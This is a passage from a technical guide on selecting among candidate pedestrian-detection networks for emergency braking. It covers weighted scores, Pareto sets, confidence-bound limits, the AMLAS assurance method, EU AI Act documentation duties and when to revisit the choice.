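| Tail latency | 50 ms | 82 ms | 48 ms | 22 ms |

The team held out each fifth of its drives in turn, which let it score 10,000 pedestrians, each in one image at a distance of 30 m or less. It scored the 2,000 people filmed at night in a second image, at 50 m. These rates are for single images, so they cannot be compared with the limits on missed encounters. Calibration error was measured in clear weather, before temperature scaling. Tail latency is the 99th percentile. Its limit is new because the carmaker wants a second program to share the processor.

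### Weighted scores

The usual way to combine figures in different units is to give the best candidate on each criterion 1 point, the worst 0, and the others a proportionate share. B's latency, for example, earns 0.57, because B is 34 ms faster than A out of a range of 60 ms. The team then multiplies the points by weights and adds them up:

| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five equal | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
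| Average precision 40%, others 15% each | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Night misses 40%, others 15% each | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Average precision 50%, night misses 50% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Someone could defend any of these weightings, and each candidate comes first, alone or tied, in at least one row. In the second row, A wins because its average precision offsets a dangerous weakness, even though it misses more than twice as many people at night as C.

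The scores also depend on which other candidates are compared. Suppose the team adds a detector with an average precision of only 0.30 and middling results on the other criteria. The difference in average precision between A and C now looks small, and with equal weights C beats A by 0.78 to 0.60, although neither detector has changed.

Hesse and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison of 326 classifiers by measuring every network against a fixed mean and standard deviation. When they recalculated these from random samples of 100 networks, the rankings hardly changed (the average rank correlation was 0.97). They also doubled the weight of one quality, or one group of qualities, at a time. The top five stayed much the same in most cases, but Hiera, a family of transformers, moved to the top when class balance counted double. A team can run the same check in a few minutes. If a modest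 change in the weights changes the winner, the score alone is not enough to choose a network.

### The Pareto set

Finding the Pareto set requires no weights. The set contains every candidate that no other candidate matches or beats on all criteria. If B were worse than C on one criterion and no better on any other, the team could drop B without discussing priorities.

Here the method eliminates none of the candidates. A has the fewest near misses, C has the fewest night misses, and B has fewer night misses than A and higher average precision than C. This is common when there are many criteria. If 20 candidates had unrelated scores, about four of them would be in the Pareto set with two criteria, and about 14 with five. Real criteria tend to improve together, so the set is usually smaller, but it can still be too large to settle the choice.

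Being in the Pareto set also does not prove that a detector is safe, because the set includes detectors that are excellent on one criterion and terrible on the rest. Small chance differences can also keep a candidate in the set. If the team leaves out average precision and treats the near-miss rates of B and C as equal, C matches or beats B on every remaining criterion, and B drops out of the set.

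### Limits on the upper confidence bound

The pass-or-fail limits rule out A, the benchmark leader, because it fails on night misses and latency, and its other results cannot compensate. B fails only on calibration, by 0.01, and C passes every limit.

As in the final check, the team compares each miss limit with the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. For C's near misses, if all pedestrians count as independent, this is:

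1.6% + 1.645 × √(0.016 × 0.984/10,000) ≈ 1.81%

Allowing for shared drives, again with 40 people per drive and a correlation of 0.05, widens the margin by a factor of about 1.7:

| | Measured | Upper bound, independent | Upper bound, shared drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, near | 1.2% | 1.38% | 1.51% |
| B, near | 1.5% | 1.70% | 1.84% |
| C, near | 1.6% | 1.81% | 1.95% |
| A, night | 6.5% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
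| B, night | 3.4% | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| C, night | 3.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% |

B and C meet both miss limits even in the last column, though C only just meets the near-pedestrian limit. The results don't show that A meets the night limit, and every candidate needs that evidence. A's night result could still be bad luck, since the lower end of its interval is 4.9% with shared drives.

B's failure is different because temperature scaling can probably repair it. After rescaling, the team measures the calibration error again and repeats the tests for late detections and false stops, because the braking logic uses the confidences. If the error falls to 0.03 and nothing else changes, B passes too.

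Limits also have drawbacks. They would rule out a detector that missed only 0.5% of near pedestrians but took 51 ms, yet keep one that missed 1.6% in 49 ms. They also don't rank the candidates that pass. If none pass, the team will be tempted to relax whichever limit its favourite failed.

### B against C

The main argument for B is that it misses ten fewer near pedestrians per 10,000 than C, and these are the pedestrians the car has least time to avoid. B's miss rate is also further below the limit, so B is more likely to pass the locked test. If that test is as large as the validation data and the true miss rates equal the measured ones, the upper bound on the miss rate for near pedestrians has about a 75% chance of being below 2% for B, and a little under 60% for C. Calibration is easy to correct, so it would be a poor reason to reject B.

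C's supporters can answer that it passed without repairs and misses eight fewer people at night, when drivers are less help. If drivers overlook three pedestrians in ten at night and one in ten by day, as assumed earlier, eight extra night misses leave about 2.4 people whom neither the detector nor the driver sees, while ten extra daytime misses leave one. However, a detector that misses someone at 50 m still has 20 m in which to find them.

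Both differences may be due to chance. If B and C share about half their misses, the paired test gives p-values of about 0.5 for near pedestrians and 0.4 at night.

They differ more clearly in latency, where B has 2 ms to spare and C has 28 ms. A busy scene or a small software update could use up B's margin.

To test how far the choice depends on weights, the team can score each result by its distance from the limit, as a fraction of the limit. This scale does not change when a candidate joins or leaves. After recalibration, the scores are:

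| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Night misses | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Tail latency | 0.04 | 0.56 |

If a computer draws the weights evenly at random, C scores highest about 97% of the time, but nearly all of its advantage comes from latency. If there is no value in running faster than the limit requires, B scores highest whenever near misses weigh more than 1.6 times as much as night misses, a ratio many safety engineers would accept. The choice therefore depends on whether the carmaker has a use for the spare time.

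It probably does, so C is the better choice on these figures. But before opening the locked test set, the team should try feeding C larger images, which would use some of the spare time and might reduce its near misses. That version is a new candidate and has to go through the same validation tests.

### The York method's learning stage

AMLAS, the York method that SMIRK's developers followed, covers this decision in its fourth stage, model learning. Hawkins and colleagues divide the stage into three activities.

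Developers first decide what type of model suits the problem and create candidate models. They record their reasons for the choice in a model development log, much as applicants do under EASA's LM-02. The model need not be a neural network. For medical prognosis from a few measurements, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that decision trees may be more appropriate, because doctors can follow the steps that led to the prognosis.

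Next, developers test each candidate against the safety requirements, using internal test data that was not used to create it. If none passes, they go back to the data or the requirements. For example, if many errors occur in bright sunlight, they may need to collect more images taken in those conditions. If several candidates pass, Hawkins and colleagues treat the choice between them as a multi-objective optimisation problem, which may have several Pareto-optimal answers. In their example, five models all exceed the minimum accuracy for each of ten classes of object, but each is best at a different class. The right trade-off may differ between urban and rural areas.

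The third activity is to write the safety argument. Its main claim is that the development of the model was sufficient, and the supporting claims are:

- The selected model meets the safety requirements on the internal test data.
- The type of model is appropriate for the requirements.
- The developers chose its parameters appropriately.
- The development process was appropriate.

The internal test results support the claim about the requirements, and the development log is the evidence for the other three claims. The log is therefore important, but relying on it is a weakness in the argument, because the developers write it themselves and can record reasons they came up with after making the choice.

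The record of an architecture choice may contain little, as one worked example shows. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe a detector for British road signs. They choose YOLO because others have used it successfully in automated driving, and record the choice with its known benefits and problems. They then train many models, keep those that meet the limits on missed signs and false detections, and suggest picking a Pareto-optimal one. They select among the trained models systematically, but base the choice of architecture on precedent and record no rejected alternative.

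Past use is reasonable evidence that a design can work, but weak evidence that it is the best available. ResNet-50, one of the most widely used image networks, came 214th of 326 in Hesse and colleagues' combined ranking. For the pedestrian detector, the claim that the type of model is appropriate would be much stronger with the results for A and B alongside those for C.

Paterson and colleagues accept that developers also care about speed, reuse and interpretability, but require evidence that decisions made for these reasons do not compromise the safety requirements. C's small size is therefore a legitimate reason to prefer it once C has passed.

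### Documentation under the EU's AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the technical documentation of a high-risk AI system has to include:

- the key design choices, with the rationale and assumptions behind them
- what the system is designed to optimise for
- any trade-offs in the technical solutions that the provider adopted to comply with the Act
- the use of pre-trained systems, and how the provider changed them
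- the reasons why the performance metrics are appropriate
- the expected accuracy, overall and for specific groups of people
- test reports, dated and signed by those responsible.

Annex IV also requires a description of the "system architecture", but this means how the software components fit together, not the layers of a network. The choice of C over A and B belongs under the key design choices. The list does not mention rejected candidates, but the rationale would be hard to judge without them.

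The provider has to prepare this documentation before putting the system on the market and keep it up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. Smaller firms may use a simplified form. In July 2026, the European Union postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I.

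The 2028 date does not apply directly to emergency braking, because cars are in Section B of Annex I and Article 11 is not among the few articles of the Act that apply directly to products in that section. According to the European Commission's *Article 109* page, new implementing rules for safety components under the vehicle safety regulation must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. Those requirements include documentation, so carmakers may face a similar duty through vehicle rules, but no date is fixed. The Commission's *Article 106* page describes the same indirect route for rail.

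Medical devices are listed in Section A (artificialintelligenceact.eu), so Annex IV will apply directly to a high-risk network that reads scans. The Commission may still narrow the duty where medical device law already gives equal protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify such cases.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Replacing the network with a different architecture would probably count as such a change. A hospital supplier that has kept good records from the start can then complete the documentation without reconstructing decisions made years earlier.

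### What the record should contain

The record should let an engineer who never met the team repeat the decision. For candidate C, it would contain:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Requirements | The hazard, every limit with its date and signatories, and the reason for the new 50 ms limit |
| Candidates | A, B, C, the larger A rejected at 180 ms and the option without a neural network, with the reason for including each |
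| Training | Recipes, pre-training data, random seeds and the number of tuning trials for each candidate |
| Data | The exact version of each split, and the conditions with few or no pedestrians |
| Results | All measurements with their intervals, including failed runs and every model scored on the validation drives |
| Decision | Why C won, the strongest case for B, and any objections from team members |
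| Known weaknesses | C's narrow margin on near pedestrians, its poor calibration in fog, and groups without evidence |
| Installed version | The weights file, compression settings, threshold, temperature, software versions and hardware |
| Review | The events that reopen the choice, and who is responsible for noticing them |

The team should write each log entry when it makes the decision. A log written at the end tends to leave out unsuccessful experiments, and the correction for selection bias depends on counting them.

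### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer from outside the team can learn more from a few specific questions than from checking that every part of the record exists:

| Question | A worrying answer |
|---|---|
| When did the team set the limits, and has it changed any? | It relaxed a limit after seeing the results |
| How many models did it score on the validation drives? | "Three", although tuning alone produced 60 |
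| Did every candidate get comparable tuning and pre-training? | The engineers tuned their favourite and used defaults for the rest |
| Do the upper bounds meet the limits, allowing for shared drives? | Only the measured rates do |
| Do the results come from the compressed network on the car's computer? | They come from the original network on a workstation |
| Which pedestrians and conditions have no evidence? | None, because the average is good |
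| Which reasonable weights would change the winner? | Nobody has checked |
| What result would have made the team choose B? | Nobody can name one |

The last question helps distinguish a decision from a justification for a choice already made. In this case, the team would have chosen B if C's upper bound for near misses had exceeded 2%, or if the carmaker had no use for spare computing time.

### When to reopen the choice

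A new leader on a public benchmark is not a reason to reopen the choice by itself, although the team can add it to the next planned comparison. A change in the conditions behind the original decision is:

- **New hardware.** If a faster computer halved A's latency to 41 ms, A would meet that limit but still fail at night.
- **New data.** More night video could reduce A's night misses. The team should retrain all three candidates, because their learning curves may cross.
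- **A new camera, compression tool or braking logic.** Each can change the misses, confidences or timing without any change to the architecture.
- **An accident or near miss.** If the cause is a weakness that the comparison never measured, the team has to measure it for every candidate.
- **A wider operational design domain.** New roads, speeds or weather may change the limits themselves.

Some changes are predictable, such as retraining C every year. The documentation listed in Annex IV includes a description of changes that the provider has determined in advance. The team can likewise agree now which tests a retrained C must pass, and then do a full comparison only if C fails any of them.

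Suppose the carmaker wants emergency braking to work at 80 km/h instead of 50. On a wet road, with the same half-second delay, the car needs about 60 m to stop, so the detector has to confirm pedestrians at twice the original distance. A child 1.2 m tall is only 18 pixels high at that range, below the team's minimum of 25. If the camera can supply the detail, the team could enlarge the network's input by 40% in each direction, which nearly doubles the pixel count. If running time grows in proportion, C would take about 43 ms and still meet the limit, while B would take about 95 ms. The team would have to measure the miss rates again at the new distance before keeping C.
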